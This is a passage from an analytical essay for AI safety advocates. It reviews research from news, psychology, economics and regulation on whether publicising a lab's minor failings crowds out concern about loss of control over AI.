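The networks covered only about a tenth of the disasters, and about a fifth of the disasters received relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster during the Olympics was 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest news period in their data had to kill about six times as many people as one in the quietest period to have the same chance.

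News coverage is a more likely explanation for the fall in relief than officials being distracted by the Games themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the fall was just as large when they left out the four summer Games that had caused political trouble, those of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. Newspapers and radio may have contributed along with television.

On average, news coverage raised a disaster's chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. A catastrophe on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would get aid anyway, and many small disasters would not get it even if the networks covered them. For disasters that the networks would report only on a slow news day, the estimated increase was around 70 points, although the margin of error includes figures as low as 20.

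A missing safety report or a restrictive contract is usually the kind of story that news outlets cover on slow days, so its timing could matter a great deal. In these data, American television news was quietest in May and June and busiest in September and November. If a modest story about a lab came out in a quiet week, it would also be less likely to take space from a warning about loss of control.

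It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI policy. Evening newscasts have a fixed length, unlike news websites. The decision was also easy to sway, since a single ambassador could make it and, for most of the period, it initially released no more than $25,000. A law on AI needs many people to agree and takes months or years, so a few busy news days should matter less.

Eisensee and Strömberg also found that the networks were around 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This is the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" they had tested for, in which one disaster leaves journalists bored with the next. If coverage of labs is similar, a report that one company skipped its safety tests would make it easier, for a few days, to get news outlets to report that another had done the same. Eisensee and Strömberg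 were careful not to rely on this result, because both disasters may have been covered only because audiences were unusually interested in disasters at the time.

### What campaign groups dropped for climate change

Advocates' own staff and money are easier to trace than public concern. In the 2000s, American environmental groups made climate change their leading cause, and critics accused them of abandoning wildlife, clean air and other causes. Boscarino (2015), in *Paving the way or crowding out?*, tested this claim using archived copies of eight groups' websites from 1998 to 2013. She expected the critics to be right, reasoning that an organisation can handle only so many issues. She counted the issues each group listed every year, before and after it put climate first.

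| Group | Year climate became a priority | Average number of issues before | Average number of issues after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental Defense Fund | 2001 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Greenpeace USA | 2004 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| National Audubon Society | 2007 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| National Wildlife Federation | 2007 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 2007 | 10.0 | 14.6 |
| Rainforest Action Network | 2007 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
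| Sierra Club | 2001 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Wilderness Society | 2008 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The first five groups listed significantly more issues afterwards, and the other three showed no statistically significant change. The Sierra Club listed about three fewer, but with only three earlier years for comparison, the test could easily have missed a real decline.

A list on a website is weak evidence of effort, because adding a page takes almost no work. Accounts are better evidence. In the late 1990s the Environmental Defense Fund spent $6.1 million of its $18.7 million programme budget on climate change. By 2013 it spent more than $47 million out of $101 million. Climate's share had grown from a third to almost half, but spending on other causes had also grown, from about $12.6 million to about $54 million.

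At the Natural Resources Defense Council, climate's share of spending appears to rise from at most 22 per cent before 2009 to at least 46 per cent from then on, partly because the group began reporting climate and clean-energy spending as one figure that year. Greenpeace moved in the opposite direction after 2009 and spent more on oceans than on climate.

Boscarino's conclusion that the charge of neglect has no empirical basis goes too far. All eight groups put climate first, so there is no group that did otherwise to compare them with. They were also raising more money over the period, which made it easier to add causes without choosing between them. An AI safety organisation with six staff and a flat budget is less able to do that.

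The groups kept many older causes partly by presenting them as climate issues. By 2013 climate was one of the Natural Resources Defense Council's seven priorities, and the council mentioned it prominently in five of the other six. One staff member whom Boscarino interviewed worried that people who are sceptical about climate change become more sceptical of whatever campaigners connect to it. Similarly, people who doubt that AI could cause extinction could become more sceptical of a complaint about chatbots and children if campaigners always connected it to extinction.

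Politicians' time may have been scarcer than the groups' money. Boscarino quotes a British environmental lobbyist who could get a meeting with the prime minister about climate change, but couldn't get one with even the environment secretary about biodiversity. This is a single anecdote, but counting web pages would not reveal this kind of shortage.

### Counts of AI news by type of risk

The archives for AI are much shorter. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the negative effects each article described, and found 47,731 in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. They sorted these into six kinds, of which societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential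 risks and environmental risks.

Existential risk came fifth out of six in a period that included the first big wave of warnings about extinction. But a ranking for one period cannot show that the four kinds above it displaced it, since existential risk might have received just as little coverage if nobody had written about them. The sample also underrepresents newspapers that charge readers, which may cover AI differently from free ones. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls.

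The choice of categories matters as much as the sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) groups environmental harm with socioeconomic harm, and the combined category is the most common. Environmental risk can therefore rank first or last, depending on which harms it is grouped with. An advocate who wants to know whether data-centre water use is displacing warnings about loss of control needs monthly counts of both subjects, which neither ranking provides. Both rankings also predate the data-centre votes of 2026.

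### Did extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The spring of 2023 is closer to a test, because the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March and a May statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of several labs brought the subject wide attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, was among those who warned that such talk would shift resources and legislators' attention away from existing harms.

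Google searches give little support to the claim that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. After the warnings spread, searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright all rose, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. The searches that rose might have risen more without the warnings. A simple model of search data from January 2022 onwards, which allows for interest in AI as a whole, estimates how interest in existential risk affected interest in fourteen topics, people and organisations concerned mostly with present harms. For ten of them, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk appeared to raise interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the labs, and to lower interest in copyright and, very slightly, in AI ethics.

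The estimates depend on the assumption that only general interest in AI affected both sets of searches. This is unlikely, since a Senate hearing or a popular documentary could raise interest in extinction and in Bender on the same day. Searches are also a poor measure of concern, because people look up things they have heard of but do not care about. The results make a large distraction effect less plausible, but a small effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

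Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work of this kind. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities set before the warnings. The announcement may also have been a reaction to the warnings, in which case the attention they drew helped raise money for work on present harms.

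The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most severe risks. A few days later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. The summit had only two days to divide among its subjects, while an executive order can be made longer to cover more.

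Safety advocates mostly need to know whether, conversely, publicity for a lesser failing reduces attention to loss of control. The evidence from 2023 addresses this only indirectly. Present harms already had their own campaigners, funders and reporters when the extinction warnings arrived, which may have helped them keep public attention. Loss of control has fewer of each, so it could be easier to displace.

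## What surveys and experiments show about audiences

Archives record what newspapers printed and what governments did, but not what readers worried about afterwards. Experiments can measure those worries, at least for a few minutes. Repeated surveys of the same people can track their worries for longer, but make it harder to tell what caused a change.

### Warnings of catastrophe and concern about present harms

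*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

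Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. They realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

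| Question about immediate harms | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They reasonably concluded that there was no consistent sign of distraction.

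The fall of 0.42 in May deserves more attention because it is the largest change in the table and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also roughly fits the idea that reading about extinction distracts people from bias, since they might still expect AI to be biased but think it matters less. The larger June experiment did not repeat the result, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points in June is unlikely.

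The May and June results differ by more than chance would easily explain. Half of the May participants were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while the June participants were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might be the cause.

When these results came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for policy had been distracted. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They think the experiments are evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

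The ratings are also limited because a participant can give every risk ten out of ten, so concern about one can rise without concern about another falling. Zhu's polls, by contrast, made people choose. Someone could leave the Zurich experiment as worried about bias as before, but name extinction when a pollster asked for AI's biggest problem. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which would come closer to measuring salience, but their main results use the ratings.

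They also describe people as much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants did think catastrophe less likely than immediate harms, but they rated its impact about the same. This is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Either few of them were, or most impact ratings were already so high that there was little room for a difference.

### The reverse question

Neither these experiments nor the search data from 2023 show whether concern about present harms reduces concern about catastrophe, which is what safety advocates need to know. That effect may differ from the effect of concern about catastrophe on concern about present harms.

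In February, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm as well. If readers were simply learning that AI is dangerous, headlines about immediate harm should also make catastrophe seem more plausible.

But participants already thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, and people presumably hold familiar worries more firmly than strange ones. A person who half believes a warning about extinction may be relieved to read about biased hiring software, because bias is a more ordinary explanation of what is wrong with AI.

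Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could settle part of this question. One of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated catastrophic ones. Their article plots this group's June ratings beside those of people who read nothing, but the main text doesn't estimate the difference. The data are public, so an advocacy group with a statistician could easily calculate it. The estimate would cover the effect of reading about harms such as discrimination and misinformation. A story about a company stopping its staff from speaking out might affect people differently, because it gives them a reason to distrust the people in charge.

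*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, also considers only whether talk of extinction distracts from current harms. It finds the premises of that argument largely unsupported. It also points out that political leaders who focus on one kind of problem don't necessarily neglect the other, which applies equally to the claim that talk of current harms distracts from extinction.

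Research on how to talk about AI risk mostly doesn't fill this gap either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. If they are right, an advocate loses little by replacing an extinction message with one about a concrete failing.

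But weak mobilisation before 2026 is poor evidence against the message, because the groups delivering it were tiny. The autumn 2026 surge in attention to AI risk also followed a warning about extinction, though that warning accompanied a resignation.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a randomised test on AI experts. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose only slightly, and the result was inconclusive. Most experts had probably met the warnings' arguments already, so a short passage had little chance of changing their minds. The public has heard these arguments less often.

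Researchers could test how reading about a lab's failing affects which AI problems people consider most important. They would randomly assign people to read about a failing at a lab, loss of control, both, or neither. A week later, they would ask them to name the biggest problems with AI before showing them any list. The group that read about both matters most in practice, because a campaign on exit contracts will usually reach people who are also hearing about extinction from someone else.

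### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one risk leaves less for others. If she is right, every scandal about a chatbot would make people somewhat less worried about extinction.

Early evidence gave the hypothesis some support. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe research on Argentine farmers in which greater concern about climate change went with less concern about politics. They also cite British and American work suggesting that recession reduced concern about climate change, and a Japanese study which found that people worried more about some threats and less about others after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster. But recessions and disasters change many things besides worry, including what newspapers print and what politicians talk about.

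COVID-19 offered a better test because it arrived suddenly and climate change did not cause it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into the country's lockdown.

Participants' views on climate change hardly changed. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the participant's own family, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

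Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent, although people thought climate change was just as serious as before.

Evensen and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. Between the two surveys, Britain also saw school climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and heavy coverage of wildfires in Australia, which may have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. The researchers doubt this, because the pandemic affected everyone's life, while only 3 per cent of participants said that they or a family member had joined the strikes. The questions also measured beliefs more than feelings, and a person can consider climate change extremely serious without worrying about it.

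Evensen and colleagues suggest that their result may be explained by climate change having become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry in the decade since the 2008 recession. This explanation is less comforting for AI safety advocates than the result itself, because loss of control over AI has had much less time to become a lasting worry. It may be more like climate change in 2008, when a competing crisis did seem to reduce concern.

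Concern about an issue also seems hard to increase once it is settled. Participants who had heard about the strikes, the wildfires or melting glaciers were no more likely than others to have changed their view of how serious climate change was. Advocates for a newer issue may therefore lose more from competition with other issues and gain more from publicity.

A Belgian study gives some support to the finite pool idea, though less than its summary suggests. In *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, Verachtert, Stiers and Hooghe (2022) surveyed 634 people, nearly all of them parents of schoolchildren, in September 2019 and June 2020. Some individual measures of environmental concern fell, but the combined attitude score fell only from 0.737 to 0.731 on a scale of 0 to 1. Parents also reported sorting and reducing waste slightly more than before.

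The average change was small, but attitudes moved in opposite directions in different groups. Verachtert and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that green measures should wait in order to save the economy. They estimate that environmental attitudes fell by about 0.05 among people who completely agreed and rose by about 0.02 among those who completely disagreed. This looks like competition between worries, and they treat it as the best evidence in their data for a zero-sum game.

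A simpler explanation is that people who had lost interest in the environment for any reason would be more willing to agree that green measures could wait. The researchers asked about the economy only in June 2020, so they could not tell which change came first. Their question also made people choose between the economy and the environment, so the answers would probably show a trade-off even if people felt none.

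#### Worry and attention

Much of the disagreement in this research comes from treating attention and worry as the same thing. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured them separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it.

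The data behind this are unusually broad. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. But the effects in the surveys were tiny. In the paper's accompanying tables, a hundredfold rise in daily COVID-19 cases went with a rise of roughly 0.05 points in worry about climate change and a fall of about the same size in how much people thought about it. How much they discussed it did not clearly change.

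The same tables show that, among 5,059 Americans in April 2020, each additional point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change and 0.17 points more about the economy, but almost no change in worry about illegal immigration. These figures control for party and ideology. Part of the pattern is probably due to some people worrying about everything, but that would not explain why immigration was different. Seeing COVID-19 and climate change as similar accounted for only some of the link between worries about them.

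This is modest evidence for Scott Alexander's view that worry about one problem increases worry about related ones. People presumably see two complaints about the same AI company as more alike than a virus and climate change, so worry should spread between the complaints at least as easily.

Separating worry from attention also helps to explain why another study supported the finite pool. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and with less emotion. The drop in tweets shows a drop in attention, which Sisco and colleagues also found. The drop in emotion is better evidence of reduced worry, but the people who kept tweeting about climate change during the pandemic may have been scientists and campaigners who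 write less emotionally.

People's continued worry about extinction is only partly good news for a campaign. If a scandal about water use takes their attention for three months, they would still tell a pollster they worry about extinction, but that won't help an advocate much during those months.

#### War in Ukraine

If people had a fixed supply of worry, a war at home should use up most of it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023, about a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. Respondents said how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

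Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44 per cent of those who reported relatively little impact. The gap remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek allowed for age, sex, region and whether people lived in a town. People whom the war had affected heavily but not completely showed no significant difference.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma makes people more alert to other dangers. Their data fit that explanation, but the survey took place only once, so it cannot show that anyone's worry rose. The data also fit more ordinary explanations. People who choose the most extreme answer to one question may do the same on the next. Ukraine was also in a drought, and a family that had lost its home or savings had good reason to fear bad weather more than a family that hadn't.

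However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of the stresses on young people, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflict. The Ukrainian survey is therefore decent evidence against a strict version of the finite pool of worry, in which more worry about one threat always means less about another. It isn't good evidence that one crisis generally increases worry about others.

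### Two crises in one message

People might stay worried about a threat but become less willing to pay for action against it. Surveys of worry would miss this form of crowding out, which matters a great deal to campaigners. In April 2022 the polling company YouGov ran an experiment on this with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries and asked them all about taxes on fossil fuels.

Some participants first read a sentence about the climate crisis. Others read a version that also mentioned either COVID-19 or Russian aggression, or one stressing that the damage from climate change might be far off or never come. A control group read nothing about any crisis.

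| What people read first | Share who supported fuel taxes |
| --- | --- |
| No crisis | about 28 per cent |
| Climate crisis | about 40 per cent |
| Climate crisis, with distant and uncertain damage | about 37 per cent |
| Climate crisis and COVID-19 | about 30 per cent |
| Climate crisis and Russian aggression | about 30 per cent |

Mentioning a second crisis cancelled most of the support gained by mentioning the climate, and reduced support much more than admitting that the harm was distant and uncertain. Higher energy prices do not explain this well, because mentioning COVID-19 reduced support as much as mentioning the war, which directly affected fuel costs. Poorer people did not react more strongly either.

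This is the clearest experimental sign of crowding out among audiences, and because participants were randomly assigned what to read, it is better evidence of cause than the panel surveys. But adding a second crisis only cancelled the gain in support from reading about the climate crisis alone. It did not push support below the level among people who had read about no crisis. The researchers also worded the sentences to contrast the other crisis with the climate crisis, which may have suggested to readers that the climate could wait. A newspaper that prints separate articles about two crises on the same page does not contrast them in this way.

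German evidence also suggests that the effect may not be general. Rinscheid and Koos, in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, describe a 2022 experiment with 5,438 people. The economic consequences of the war did not reduce their willingness to change their own behaviour for the climate. Changing one's behaviour is different from supporting a tax, so both results may be right.

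The fuel-tax experiment gives advocates a reason to avoid a long list of complaints. A leaflet that covers extinction, water use and exit contracts may persuade fewer people to support strict limits on AI than a leaflet about extinction alone. But Zhu's recession result suggested that a complaint is less likely to detract from the warning about extinction if the leaflet explains how the two are connected.

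### Small remedies and large ones

Publicizing a minor failing could also backfire if the lab fixes it. If a lab cancels its exit contracts or publishes the safety reports it had promised, people may conclude that somebody is dealing with AI and lose interest in a law. Critics of campaigns against ocean plastic have raised a similar worry about easy environmental remedies.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested this with climate policy in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. They presented a carbon tax, which would cut emissions substantially but cost people money, alongside a "nudge", a small change to the way people make a choice. The nudge would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out.

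In six experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax was lower when a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default was also on offer. The researchers think the nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. When they made clear how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and it did not become less popular.

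An advocate campaigning for better safety reports can easily make the same correction by saying, in the same paragraph, that a report does not make a dangerous system controllable. If the climate result carries over, this should not put off people who support better reports.

The result should apply most strongly where a small remedy looks like a weaker version of the large one. For example, a voluntary promise to pause development can seem to make a law requiring a pause unnecessary. The result is less likely to apply to exit contracts, because people who want a law against uncontrollable AI would not mistake a better employment contract for one. Participants in the experiments judged hypothetical policies, so the findings cannot show whether voters who had lived with a nudge for five years would still oppose the tax.

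Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found in *Moderating spillover* that focusing on people's own green behaviour rarely reduces their support for climate policy and can increase it. This seems to contradict the nudge experiments, but a nudge is something a government or company does for people, who can then feel that the problem is being dealt with. People who change their own habits have made an effort, and may come to see themselves as caring about the climate.

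Campaigns against AI labs can involve either kind of step. A reader who learns that OpenAI has released former staff from their agreements has done nothing and may just feel reassured, while a customer who cancels a ChatGPT subscription in protest has taken a side. On this evidence, a campaign on a secondary failing is less likely to weaken support for stricter measures if it gives people something to do and doesn't present the lab's concession as settling the matter. This conclusion is very tentative until someone tests it on AI, because the two sets of climate experiments also differ in other ways.

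### How far a few small outlets can reach

All these experiments showed people a message directly, which real campaigns struggle to do. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) studied what happens when people have to come across articles on their own.

The researchers recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small, that were willing to give up some control over timing. In each test, a few of the outlets prepared articles on one broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two weeks that they expected to be similar, then randomly selected one for the articles to appear in. It is usually hard to tell whether journalists started a discussion or joined one. In this experiment, the journalists could not have been reacting to the public's interest that week, because they had not chosen the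 week.

The articles produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts in the policy area over the week. That was equal to 62.7 per cent of a normal day's posts, or a rise of about 9 per cent across the seven days. This is impressive for a handful of small publications, and it suggests that advocates who can't get into The New York Times can still affect a national discussion if several outlets cover the same subject at the same time.

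Posts measure discussion, and a person who posts about a subject may have cared about it for years. Twitter users were never typical of voters, and the platform has changed considerably since these experiments. The result also covers only posts about the articles' subject, so it cannot show whether people posted less about anything else.

But the method could show that if researchers used it on AI. Several outlets could agree to publish articles about exit contracts in a randomly chosen week. The researchers would then count posts about the contracts and posts about loss of control, and compare both counts with those from the week without articles.

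## How companies respond when one failing is publicised

Publicity about one failing can change the criticised practice, the company's other practices, and what its competitors do. Advocates who check only the criticised practice can badly misjudge their campaign. For example, a lab might publish its overdue safety reports by taking researchers off harder problems, which would meet the campaign's demand but could make AI more dangerous. Competitors might also start publishing reports, a benefit the campaign hadn't asked for.

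### Visible and hidden tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Older models of incentive pay missed this problem because they gave the worker a single task.

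Rewarding one task can harm another if the two compete for the worker's time. Holmström (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, calls tasks substitutes if spending more time on one makes it harder to spend time on the other. If they are not substitutes, an employer can strongly reward a measurable task without harming the other.

Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers. Of these, v write safety reports, which anyone can read, and u study how to control future systems, work that outsiders can hardly judge. One more researcher is worth 6 − v to the lab on reports and 10 − u on control. The lab moves people between the two until these values are equal. Three then work on reports and seven on control, and both values are 3.

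Then a campaign about missing reports raises the value of each researcher on reports by 4, so adding another is worth 10 − v to the lab. The effect on control research depends on how easily the lab can hire.

| Situation | Researchers on reports | Researchers on control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the campaign | 3 | 7 |
| Campaign, and the lab cannot hire | 5 | 5 |
| Campaign, and hiring costs start at 3 and rise by 0.5 with each recruit | 6 | 6 |
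| Campaign, and the lab can hire any number at a cost of 3 each | 7 | 7 |

The same campaign takes two people, one or none away from control research. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so the last row, in which control research loses no one, is probably too optimistic for work that only they can do. It is more realistic for work that a lab can give to technical writers or lawyers. For example, cancelling a restrictive exit contract takes almost no research time.

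Pressure on a lab to do one task can also lead it to do more of another. For example, a lab cannot honestly report the results of a dangerous-capability test without running the test, so pressure to report them can lead to more testing.

Holmström and Milgrom mostly assumed that the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, which guarantees that pressure diverts some effort. Their model therefore does not prove that pressure always does so, and whether labs behave this way is an empirical question.

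Holmström and Milgrom advised employers to reward a measurable task less when the worker also has a task that is hard to measure, and sometimes to pay a fixed wage. Advocates cannot set a lab's incentives so precisely, because customers, investors and governments also put pressure on it. But Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer does better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. An advocate who wants better safety reports could therefore ask the lab to fund a separate reporting team.

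Holmström's lecture also describes how people can improve a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Wells Fargo checked its branch managers' sales performance daily, and some of them opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A lab could respond to criticism in a similar but milder way, by publishing a longer safety report that describes no additional tests.

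### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on how publicity affects competitors comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about most employers whose penalties after an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, and employers could not try to stay just below the cutoff because OSHA had not announced it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could therefore compare what happened around workplaces on either side of the cutoff almost as if OSHA had chosen at random which to publicise.

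A 2017 draft of the study, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), reports that after a press release, inspectors found about 1.7 fewer violations per visit at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. This was a 73 per cent fall from the roughly 2.4 they would otherwise have found. The improvement lasted at least three years. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance.

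Johnson estimated in the draft that one press release prevented at least as many violations as 40 inspections, and raised the figure to 210 in the published paper. The increase probably comes mostly from counting more workplaces, since Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* include those up to 50 kilometres away.

Johnson also checked whether employers near a factory criticised in a press release fixed only the kinds of violation it named, for example by fitting guardrails after reading that the factory was missing them. Other violations fell at least as much, which is good evidence that attention to one safety practice did not crowd out others.

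The OSHA study is weaker evidence about hidden work. OSHA's inspectors look for many kinds of violation, so an employer gains little by improving one and neglecting another. The multitask model predicts that effort will shift away from work nobody checks, but inspection records don't cover that work. Injury data help partly, because neglecting hidden safety work should eventually hurt someone. Where a penalty had fallen just above the cutoff for publicity, inspections prompted by deaths or multiple hospitalisations fell by about 47 per cent among nearby workplaces in the same sector. Such accidents are rare, and the result was barely statistically significant.

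The publicised employers seem to have improved too, but Johnson had few of them to compare and called this result only suggestive.

A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby employers in counties with above-average union presence, but had no clear effect in other counties. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) suggests this is most likely because bad publicity helps workers make demands and unions help them press those demands. AI researchers may have similar power without a union, because a lab would struggle to replace them. If so, a story that a lab's own staff read and believe could matter more than one that reaches many more people outside the lab.

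An advocacy group should not expect effects this large. OSHA's press releases described violations that its inspectors had found and penalised, so nearby employers could see what they might be accused of. A campaigner who accuses a lab of recklessness has no inspection report to cite, and other labs may decide the accusation doesn't apply to them.

### Governments that reform and repress

Governments' responses to public criticism are less encouraging than employers'. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, counting criticism from Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights. After criticism, governments often protected political rights somewhat better, for example by holding elections. But they continued to use killing, torture and other political terror, and sometimes used more.

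Hafner-Burton's measures of criticism do not separate one type of abuse from another, so we cannot tell from the data whether these governments fixed the abuse that critics had named and got worse on others. For example, a government that held an election may have been responding to a report about torture.

The effects are also small and uncertain. The improvement in political rights was not statistically significant in the main estimates, and was only marginally significant when Hafner-Burton tried to correct for how critics choose their targets. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise in torture of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, but critics may have noticed countries that were already getting worse. Hafner-Burton controlled for earlier repression, but the correction for critics' choices worked poorly for terror.

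Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the pattern, and both could apply to companies. The first is that some reforms are easier than others. A president can pass an election law but may not control the police officers who beat prisoners. Similarly, labs can change their safety policies more easily than they can improve their research on control.

The other explanation is that some governments use violence to cancel out the reforms they make. A ruler who agrees to hold an election may have opposition supporters beaten to avoid losing. The government makes the second abuse worse on purpose, whereas in the multitask model the hidden task suffers only because people are busy with the visible one. A lab that agreed to publish all its dangerous-capability tests could similarly cancel out that reform by running fewer tests.

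OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a later analysis of Reuters reports, which found that shaming by human rights groups did not improve governments' conduct by itself but could do so when combined with other pressure. Snyder (2019) also calls the findings mixed and conditional. Johnson's results fit this pattern, since publicity changed employers' behaviour only where workers had the power to follow it up.

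### The Gender Shades audits

The closest comparison to AI labs is an audit of facial analysis software. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed whether the person in a photograph was male or female. Their 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, found that the products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports an August 2018 retest of the three products, along with two from companies that the first audit had not named.

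| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
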